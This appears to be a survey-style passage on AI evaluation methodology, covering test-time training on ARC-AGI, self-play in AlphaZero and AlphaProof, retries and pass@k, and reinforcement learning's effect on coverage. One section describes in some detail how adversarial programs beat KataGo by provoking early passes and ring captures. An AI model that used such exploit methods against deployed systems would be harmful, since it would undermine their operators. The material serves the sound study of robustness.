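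In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, an entrant's program can adapt to all the hidden tasks together. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, one run covers all 240 tasks, so the program has all their examples available at once. At about three examples per task, that is roughly 700 solved pairs in exactly the style of the test.

The difference became important in June 2025, when the Singapore company Sapient published its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM had only 27 million parameters, and Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 tasks. Sapient credited the design, which couples a slow "planning" module with a fast "working" one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that the model was good for its size, scoring 32% on the semi-private tasks. But an ordinary network of the same size came within about 5 points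 of HRM when trained the same way.

Of HRM's 960 training tasks, 400 came from the public training set, 160 from ConceptARC and 400 from the evaluation set itself. HRM trained only on the solved examples in the evaluation tasks, never on the answers to their test grids, so this was not a leak. When ARC Prize retrained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still scored 31%, three quarters of its original score.

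HRM also doesn't receive the examples when it answers. It receives an input grid and an identification number for the puzzle, and it must have stored the rule for that number in its weights during training. ARC Prize describes this as memorising solutions, which is a little misleading, because HRM still has to apply the stored rule to a grid it hasn't solved before. But it can't answer a puzzle whose number was missing from its training, so anyone who gave it a new ARC task, even with three clear examples, would have to train it again to get an answer.

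ARC Prize did not have time to train HRM on one task at a time, but guessed that it would score close to the 21% of CompressARC, a program that starts from random weights on every puzzle (Liao and Gu, *ARC-AGI without pretraining*). Vakde did run this comparison on a different small network, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The network was an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models), trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

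| Examples used in training | HRM | Vakde's transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Other public tasks and all the test tasks | 41% | 44% |
| All the test tasks, nothing else | 31% | — |
| One test task at a time | about 21% (a guess) | 20% |

All these scores are for the public evaluation tasks. If the guess for HRM is right, about 10 points of its score came from the public tasks and another 10 from examples from the other test tasks. Vakde's experiment removed both sources at once, so we can't tell how much of the 24 points came from each. Either way, a system's result on one puzzle depended a good deal on which other puzzles it had trained on.

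Joint adaptation doesn't help every system. When Akyürek and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the ARC tasks, their model solved 7 fewer of the 29 tasks, though the same change raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard. They suggest that ARC tasks look too much alike, so the model confuses their rules, whereas written instructions distinguish the language tasks. HRM and Vakde's transformer have a separate label for each puzzle, which may be how they avoid the problem. Removing the labels from Vakde's transformer lowered its score from 44% to 24%.

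Small networks that learn one task at a time can also score well above 20%. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck compared two of them on ARC-AGI-1, resetting each one after every task. VARC, which treats grids as images, scored 35.5% without pretraining and 40% with it. TRM, a simplified successor to HRM, went from 19.6% to 37.5%, so pretraining cut VARC's lead from about 16 points to about 2.5. Giving the models about twenty times as much practice on each test task raised the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points, but increased computing time for 400 tasks from under 20 hours on one chip to at least 148. Each setting had only one run, so small differences could be noise.

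The same kind of network has since improved, at least on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, using the same training and test data as the original version of TRM, which learned from the test tasks jointly. The 76-million-parameter model from the 2026 contest scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, but a model trained from scratch can still practice on millions of synthetic puzzles before the test begins.

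Some systems combine several kinds of practice. *How to Train Your HRM* studies a schedule of pretraining on public tasks, then training on all the evaluation tasks, then deliberately overfitting a separate model to each task.

### Carrying lessons into later tasks

Cumulative adaptation is more common in games, where one level often prepares a player for the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that keeps its learned weights across games and levels. In May 2026, the agent scored 63.1% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. That score alone doesn't show whether keeping the weights helped, since the agent might have done equally well starting fresh each time.

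*Continual-ARC* isolates the effect of learning from the test's examples by running two copies of a system, one that keeps what it learns and one that the testers reset. A developer could make the learning copy look better by weakening the reset copy, so the testers flag a result if the reset copy does worse than one of the system's own models would do alone at the same cost or less. The testers also use rented machines to run systems that train their weights, because the test items would remain available on a developer's own machine after the test.

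An agent can also learn during a test without any change to its weights, as Frieder's 2026 contest system does in ARC-AGI-3. Each agent tries a short series of moves to check a guess about the game's rules. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files, which it can reread after its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) fills up. The system's best score on the public leaderboard was 75.56.

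One of Frieder's selected submissions for the games switches to different weights six hours into the run. Frieder had trained those weights beforehand by reinforcement learning, so a tester who checked only whether the weights changed during the test would mistake earlier practice for test-time training. The same tester would overlook an agent that adapted cumulatively by keeping its files from one game to the next, without changing its weights. A rule about learning during a test therefore has to cover files and context as well as weights, and specify when the testers wipe them.

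### Whether learning during the test should count

Vakde's first version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, started an argument on Twitter, where some critics called it "training on test". Vakde replied that the phrase refers to training on the answers, which stayed hidden. But this version had trained on the test inputs as well as the solved examples. While solving puzzles by hand, Vakde had noticed that the test grid often corrected a first guess at the rule. In the green and magenta puzzle, for instance, two rules fit both examples and give different results only on the test grid. A later version, which dropped the training on test inputs and made several other changes, scored higher.

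People who defend test-time training argue that ARC is supposed to measure the ability to adapt to a new rule. They say the examples are there for the solver to learn from, and that it would be odd to let a model learn by reading them but not by updating its weights. Chollet's formula supports this view because it applies regardless of where a system stores what it has learned. Chollet and colleagues treat repeatedly improving a solution to each task as the defining theme of the 2025 contest, and don't object to it.

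The opposing argument is that the score measures a procedure that includes the model, the choice of transformations, the amount of practice and the vote, rather than the model alone. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that such methods "blur the line between training and inference". In their experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 1 billion before test-time training, and the two were level afterwards. The second comparison was therefore less useful for judging which model was better. The HRM case is more extreme, because the trained network cannot take on a new puzzle until somebody runs the procedure again.

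Much of this disagreement is about what the test-taker is. If a company sells a system that updates itself on each customer's examples, the updating procedure is part of the product, so the relevant score is the one obtained with it. If the company sells a model with fixed weights, that score would overstate what customers get, though it could still be useful in an upper-bound evaluation.

The defence is more convincing for per-task adaptation than for joint adaptation, because a single ARC puzzle comes with its own examples but not those of 399 others. Vakde accepts the complaint about training on all tasks at once as "valid" but not decisive, and points out that ARC Prize tested TRM in the same way. A line in the testing policy, that the "test taker must not know what the test will be", also caused confusion. Vakde takes this to apply to the human designer, not the program. That reading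 is consistent with ARC Prize's willingness to verify HRM and with Chollet's concern about what developers can anticipate.

### What the rules support and what a report should disclose

A score with fixed weights measures how well the released model performs with a few examples in its input. If the system updates its weights on each task's examples and resets them afterward, the score estimates how often it would solve a single new puzzle of the same kind, provided the user also runs the update. If the system trains on all the tasks' examples jointly, the score estimates performance on another batch of similar size. For a single new puzzle, Vakde's 20% would be a better guide than 44%. The method that Akyürek and colleagues describe would have nothing to train on if a task had no solved examples.

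Cumulative scores also depend on the order of the tasks. A system that fails the first ten games and solves the next ten gets the same average as one that solves every second game, but only the first pattern looks like learning. That pattern could also appear if the later games were easier, so testers need to shuffle the order or test a reset copy of the system. The usual margin of error also becomes unreliable, because it is valid only if one item doesn't affect the result on another.

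To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which examples changed the system and when the testers reset it. In HRM's case, "1,000 training tasks" was a fair summary, but readers could easily have assumed that these tasks were separate from the test. A report of a score should also cover any earlier training, including on synthetic puzzles, and the amount of practice per task. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ask for this information because a difference between two published scores may come from the training rather than the design. The most useful addition would be the same system's score with the update switched off, as in the comparison between 18.3% and 47.1%, preferably with the same voting used for both scores.

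Cost figures need similar care. Vakde's 67 cents covers training and answering for all 400 tasks, or about a sixth of a cent each. But a single answer with the same chance of success would cost more, because the 44% depends on training on the whole batch. By contrast, the prices ARC Prize lists for large language models leave out pretraining, which may have included many similar puzzles.

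## Self-play and other self-made practice

Each ARC puzzle supplies only a few solved examples, so a system that trains on them soon has to invent variations. In a board game, a program can instead practice against itself for as many games as its developers can pay to run. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to supply examples or mark answers.

### How AlphaZero practised

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described DeepMind's program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). For each game it started with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it saw no human games. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for each possible move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

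1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet explored much. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.
2. **Play.** The program picks moves for both sides using π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
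3. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the following loss, where c is a small constant.

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the player lost, a prediction of 0.6 gives (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, while a prediction of −0.8 gives 0.04. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The next games use the updated network, so the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

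AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the finished version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games, about one three-hundredth of AlphaZero's total.

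*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the training method, which used nearly the same settings for all three games. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that beat Stockfish couldn't play shogi. The three results are good evidence that the method would work on another board game of this type, given its encoded rules and millions of practice games, but no evidence that a trained copy could play a game it hadn't practised.

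### Buying skill with practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet uses a simple example to show how unlimited practice can produce skill without generality. A game-playing program stores every situation it has met in a table, along with a good move for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar entry and copies the move. If developers can generate as much practice as they like, they can fill the table so densely that there is nearly always a close match. The program would then play very well but be useless at anything else.

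A person can't become a chess master this way, because the practice would take 300 careers. Human skill at chess is therefore evidence of a general ability to learn, and Chollet thinks people wrongly make the same inference about machines. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

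The table shows that high skill is possible without generality, but AlphaZero can't have worked in quite that way. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 21 million games cover about 4 billion of them, a negligible fraction. Most positions in the middle of a serious game are new to the program, and it still plays them well, so it must generalise to some extent. Matches against ordinary opponents can't show how far it generalises, because good players tend to produce the kinds of positions it has practised. A better test would steer the game into unusual positions.

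### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned from about 57 million games of self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its weights.

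The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, and won 99.9% of the games. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. This completely defeated the adversary, and they trained another.

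The new adversary used a different trick. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it plays Go so badly that a novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a collection of records from the project.

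People could use the trick too. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then, without further computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others used the method against several more Go programs.

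KataGo's developer gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the attack. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them. They also come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, the state of the group inside and how many empty points each group has left. KataGo has played many ordinary fights of similar complexity, but what it learned from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. A human beginner who knows the rule of capture, though, can see that it applies to a ring.

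The adversary's 97.3% win rate shouldn't be read as a tournament result, because it had about a million training games in which to find a weakness, and KataGo couldn't learn from its defeats. A human champion who forgot every game after playing it might also turn out to have a fatal habit. But this imbalance doesn't explain why KataGo made a kind of mistake that amateurs easily avoid. Pelrine's wins are even harder to dismiss as unfair, because he only had to study game records.

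### More practice as a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions to give it practice against rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) attacked later versions of KataGo with at least twice as much of this practice. They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary that used some form of ring.

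| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The extra practice did help. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and a separate attack that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But the practice protected KataGo mainly against the attacks it had practised. A person would see only slight differences between the rings in successive rounds and find them about equally easy to deal with, while KataGo had to learn each variation almost as a new problem.

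The fourth defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the architecture caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer doesn't have this restriction, but it lost to rings as well. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to make a program explore. They haven't proved this, and since all the programs they discuss are deep neural networks, the weakness could come from that instead.

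One attack that doesn't use rings won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. It depends on a rule against repeating an earlier board position, which almost never affects the best move. The rule is usually irrelevant in a certain arrangement of stones that KataGo often meets, and KataGo's developer thinks the network learned to ignore the rule there. The adversary sets up the rare case in which it matters. KataGo's extensive practice with the normal case may have harmed it as much as its lack of practice with the exception.

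These results support Chollet's view that practice can produce skill without much generality. But KataGo can do more than the lookup table he describes, because it plays superbly in positions it has never seen, as long as they arise from normal play. Its win rate against strong players measures that ability accurately but was a very poor predictor of how it would do against an opponent who played strangely.

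### Rules that limit practice

Test designers have tried several ways to limit the practice behind a game score. In General Game Playing, a contest that began at Stanford in 2005, the organisers reveal the rules of each game only at the match, in a formal language that programs can read. A program then has a short time, usually some minutes, before its first move, and may use it to play against itself. AlphaZero needed 5,000 chips for four hours, or 20,000 chip-hours, to overtake Stockfish. Ten minutes on a machine with four chips would be two thirds of a chip-hour, about a thirty-thousandth as much.

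A win under this rule is evidence that a program can cope with a game that neither it nor its developers prepared for, which is close to competence in novel situations. But the range of novelty is narrow. Developers know the formal language in advance and can write search methods that suit almost anything it can express, and the program never has to work out the rules or the goal for itself. A win also shows only that the program played better than the other entrants, which may all have played poorly.

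Atari 100k limits the amount of play instead. A system may make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 old video games before the testers score it. Each decision normally lasts for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second:

100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds, or about 1 hour 51 minutes

A high score shows that a system can learn one of these games from about two hours of play, which rules out practising for the equivalent of 300 careers. But the limit applies to each new system separately. Developers can run hundreds of versions on the same 26 games, keep the design that does best and report only the last two hours of play. A system can also study each recorded moment many times, or build a model of the game and practise inside it, and none of this counts towards the limit. Since the system is tested on the game it practised, the score is evidence of how quickly it learns familiar types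 of game, but little evidence that its skill would carry over to another game.

Procgen, a set of 16 games from OpenAI with software-generated levels, limits the variety of practice. In the harder standard setting, a system trains on 500 levels of a game and is then tested on levels from the full range. The setting allows 200 million training steps, 2,000 times the number allowed in Atari 100k. A good score on the test levels shows that the system hasn't just memorised the layouts of the training levels.

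Chollet's criticism of CoinRun, an earlier game with the same design, also applies to Procgen. New levels from a known generator test only local generalisation, because the game itself is familiar. Developers also have the generator and could produce unlimited practice levels, so the result depends on whether they keep to the limit of 500. A split like Procgen's wouldn't have exposed KataGo's weakness, because a new sample of KataGo's ordinary games would have contained very few rings.

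None of these rules covers everything that can affect a score. A designer could combine them by revealing a new game at the test, not explaining its rules, and counting every move from the first, which is roughly what ARC-AGI-3 does.

### AlphaProof's practice on a single problem

Self-made practice is also possible outside games, but it needs some equivalent of the rules that decide who won. In mathematics, that can be a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as the one DeepMind's AlphaProof uses. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the score of a silver medallist. *Nature* published the full method in November 2025.

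When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, it can practise on variants of it, such as simpler versions. The checker confirms which attempts are correct proofs, and AlphaProof updates its weights using the results before it returns to the original problem. Boulay, Moulin and Chai explain in course slides that this lets it discover the problem's particular structure and find proofs it couldn't find before.

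This is per-task adaptation, like the test-time training that Akyürek and colleagues used on ARC, except that the problem comes with no solved examples. AlphaProof generates its own related problems to practice on, and the checker verifies its attempts without needing known answers. The olympiad problems were new, so leaked solutions or earlier practice on those same problems can't explain the result. In that respect, the result is better evidence of adaptation than KataGo's win rate, but it is weaker evidence of learning from little experience, because AlphaProof may have attempted a great many close variants of a problem before solving it.

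AlphaProof and the geometry system also reached their silver-medal score under different conditions from the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The score is a fair estimate of what the two systems could do together with ample time and some human help, as in an upper-bound evaluation, but it doesn't show how they would have done under the students' conditions. Boulay and colleagues note that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level in 2025, faster and with more of the work in ordinary English, so the problems didn't require AlphaProof's long practice.

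AlphaProof didn't solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Its developers acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem too (Nature Asia, 2025). A checker ensures that any proof it accepts is correct, but not that the system will invent problem variants that help it find a proof.

### From games to reasoning tests

Running a computer program is another way to check an answer automatically. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes short programs and inputs for them. A computer runs each program, records the output, and rejects programs that contain errors, look unsafe or give different results on different runs. Suppose the model writes a program that doubles the numbers in a list and reverses their order, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2. The model may then have to predict the output from the input, find an input that produces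 a given output, or reconstruct the program from several inputs and their outputs. It trains on its attempts at these exercises and then writes new ones.

*Absolute Zero* starts from a pretrained language model. The "zero data" in the paper's full title means that nobody supplied a collection of practice problems, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of text and code, which may have included thousands of similar exercises. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, began with random weights, so everything it learned beyond the rules came from self-play. If a model does better on a maths test after training like that in *Absolute Zero*, the gain could be new skill or old knowledge that the training made easier to use.

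*SPIRAL* (2025) raises the same difficulty and bears directly on Chollet's argument. It trained language models by having them play simple zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, against copies of themselves, and it reports that the models then did better on reasoning tests. A lookup table of game positions would not help with a maths problem, so if the transfer is real, it is evidence that self-play can teach something more general than the game.

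Chollet's argument is compatible with such a result. He wrote in 2019 that deep-learning methods might one day generalise more strongly, but that a high score after unlimited practice couldn't demonstrate it. *SPIRAL* provides stronger evidence than a high score at the practised game, because it measures performance on a different task. But the source of the improvement is uncertain. The reasoning tests are a familiar kind of task for language models, and a little of almost any training might teach a model to write out its steps, use more of its allotted length or give its answer in the expected form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that multiple-choice practice similarly raised scores on questions whose content the models had largely known already.

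Practice can also fail to transfer. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still scored zero in simulated networks without hints after practising on hacking puzzles, although the two tasks had much more in common than a simple game and a maths test. That training wasn't self-play, so the result is only a weak reason not to assume that practice will transfer.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training one copy of a model on real games and another on the same games with the winner chosen at random. If both copies improved equally on the maths tests, the content of the games would have contributed nothing. If the first copy improved more, the experiment would be worth repeating with a model whose pretraining data is public, such as Olmo 3, and with an added test of a kind that is rare in that data. A gain on that test would be much harder to attribute to knowledge from pretraining,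 and would be evidence that self-play improves more than skill at the game itself.

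## Retries, repeated sampling and repeated submissions

AlphaProof may fail at a problem thousands of times and still get full credit for one correct proof, because the proof checker filters out the wrong attempts. Retries can raise a score a lot without any change to the system, so a score is hard to interpret unless testers report how many attempts they allowed and how they chose among them.

The word "retry" covers four different practices. A system can make several independent attempts and get credit if an outside checker accepts any of them, as with ARC's two attempts at each test input. Without a checker, the system has to pick one of its attempts, and only that answer counts. An agent can use feedback from a failed attempt in the next one, for example by reading an error message. Developers can submit many versions of a system to the same test and publish only the best score.

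### Two ways to count success

Testers summarise independent attempts with two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes as a measure of consistency, is the probability that all k succeed. To estimate them for one task, testers run the system n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

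pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes.

Suppose a system solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, so its success rate for a single attempt is 30%. The ten runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs failed in 21 of these pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Both succeeded in 3 pairs, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Calculating pass@2 as 1 − 0.7² instead gives 51%. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average, because it treats a rough estimate from ten runs as the exact success rate.

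A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which can hide large differences in reliability. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models that both score 50% with one attempt. The first succeeds half the time on every problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first model has a 75% chance of solving a problem at least once in two attempts (pass@2) and a 25% chance of solving it both times (pass^2). The second model scores 50% on both measures.

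Pass@k suits a programmer whose software can check every answer automatically, with k set to the number of attempts their budget allows. Someone without a checker gains nothing from a correct answer they can't recognise, so they need the accuracy of the one answer the system delivers. In the example above, that is 30% unless the system can choose well among its attempts. If the system has to do the same job, such as processing refunds, repeatedly without a mistake, pass^k is a better guide.

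A risk assessor worried about a persistent attacker needs an upper-bound evaluation that reports pass@k for a large k. Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 256 attempts. An assessor who ran the system only ten times would see no successes about 90% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the danger was negligible. Real attackers could do even better because they can learn from their failures, but a target that locks them out after a few attempts would keep k small.

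The same arithmetic inflates scores when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If a set of software tests accepts 1% of bad patches at random, a system that can't do the task at all has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts.

When a benchmark averages repeated runs, the extra runs make the score more precise but don't raise it. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has each agent attempt every task five times, and its leaderboard reports average accuracy with a margin of error, such as 83.4% ± 2.2. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026), an analysis of 27 entries, reports that agents passed one task, which involved installing Windows 3.11, in 6 of 123 runs. Averaging gives that task a success rate of about 5%, whereas counting any success would mark it as solved.

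### How coverage grows with more attempts

A system's coverage is the share of a test's problems that it solves at least once. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grew when language models attempted each problem up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On competition programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% after 10,000 attempts. Eight models from the Pythia family still solved none of those problems, so even 10,000 attempts don't help much when the success rate is extremely low.

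Coverage often followed a simple curve:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are negative numbers that the researchers fitted separately for each model and test. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite scores would have a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It would predict about 65% at 1,000 attempts, so quadrupling the attempts would add only about nine percentage points. Two scores are too few to test the curve, but the example shows how quickly returns diminish.

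These scores are out of date as a record of what models can do, and newer models have done far better on the related SWE-bench Verified. The gap between producing a correct answer and recognising it is of more lasting interest. On MATH, a set of maths word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then had the system choose one answer, either by majority vote or with a second model that rated the answers. A majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears only once in 10,000 attempts, and the largest improvement with either method over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

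Voting works only if a model's sampled answers agree more often when they are right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that this signal gets weaker when a model reasons at length before answering. For models with 8 billion parameters, on problems outside the study's main domain, a random correct answer had more agreement behind it than a random wrong one 86.9% of the time with reasoning off and 80.5% with reasoning on. The weaker signal matters for unfamiliar tasks because they often have no checker, so the system has to select an answer using only its own outputs.

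### Learning from a failed attempt

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume independent attempts, so they don't apply when an agent learns from its mistakes within a run. If a system succeeds 30% of the time on its first attempt, and an error message raises its chance to 50% on the second, it will solve the task within two attempts 65% of the time. Independent attempts would give 51%, so the extra 14 points come from experience during the test.

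Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied this kind of adaptation by varying the number of separate runs and the number of turns in each run, where a turn is one action and the environment's response. They compared agents before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and FrozenLake, a small navigation game. The trained agents did clearly better when they had many turns. With few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks they fell behind.

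The training mostly taught the agents to recover from errors, and didn't make them generally better at choosing the next action. From the same position in FrozenLake, the trained agent chose better than the untrained one only 42.8% of the time. But when the researchers inserted a mistake and let both agents continue, the trained agent finished successfully in 51.3% of cases and the untrained one in 38.6%. On a programming test, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. A score from a test with plenty of turns would therefore be a poor guide to how such an agent would do at a job where the first mistake can't be undone, such as deleting records from a database.

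### Whether practice adds abilities or makes them more frequent

Coverage has also become the main evidence in a debate about what models gain from practice. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave models many attempts at the same problems before and after training.

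The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them in maths, programming and visual reasoning as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a competition maths test, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the models produce solutions already available to them more often, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model increased the share of problems it could solve at every number of attempts.

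A made-up test with two problems shows how the number of attempts can determine which model scores higher. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average score with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the easier problem, but the chance of solving the harder one falls from 92% to 2.5%, so the average falls from 96% to 51%.

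The results of a smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) agree with those of Yue and colleagues. A model got 29 school maths problems wrong before the training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Someone who guessed among them at random each time would have a 98.7% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts. The base model reached a perfect score on this set with 8,192 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues suggest instead counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On harder versions of five maths tasks, the base model solved 1.1% of the problems in at least 80% of its attempts, and 12.0% after a common type of reinforcement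 learning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school maths problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guessed program would rarely pass a full set of tests. But they checked only a small number of maths problems by hand.

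Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another language model to check reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised them. On Minerva, though, the trained model showed no improvement. The judge could also make mistakes, a risk the researchers reduced by having it check each solution several times and by reading some of its verdicts themselves.

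Yang questions whether many of the reported crossovers happened at all. A model's results for 64 and 65 attempts come from nearly the same data, so one curve can drift below another by chance and stay there. Yang tested nine trained models under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it didn't survive a correction for having tested so many. The length limit made a large difference because an unfinished answer normally counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in 12.2%. With more space and 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two larger ones didn't.

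Where Yang found a real loss, it came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to these, while other problems of similar difficulty had become several times easier for it. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

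Training can also add some problems to a model's coverage while removing others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem was out of reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence that training can extend coverage. The researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts, and its coverage at 256 attempts on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

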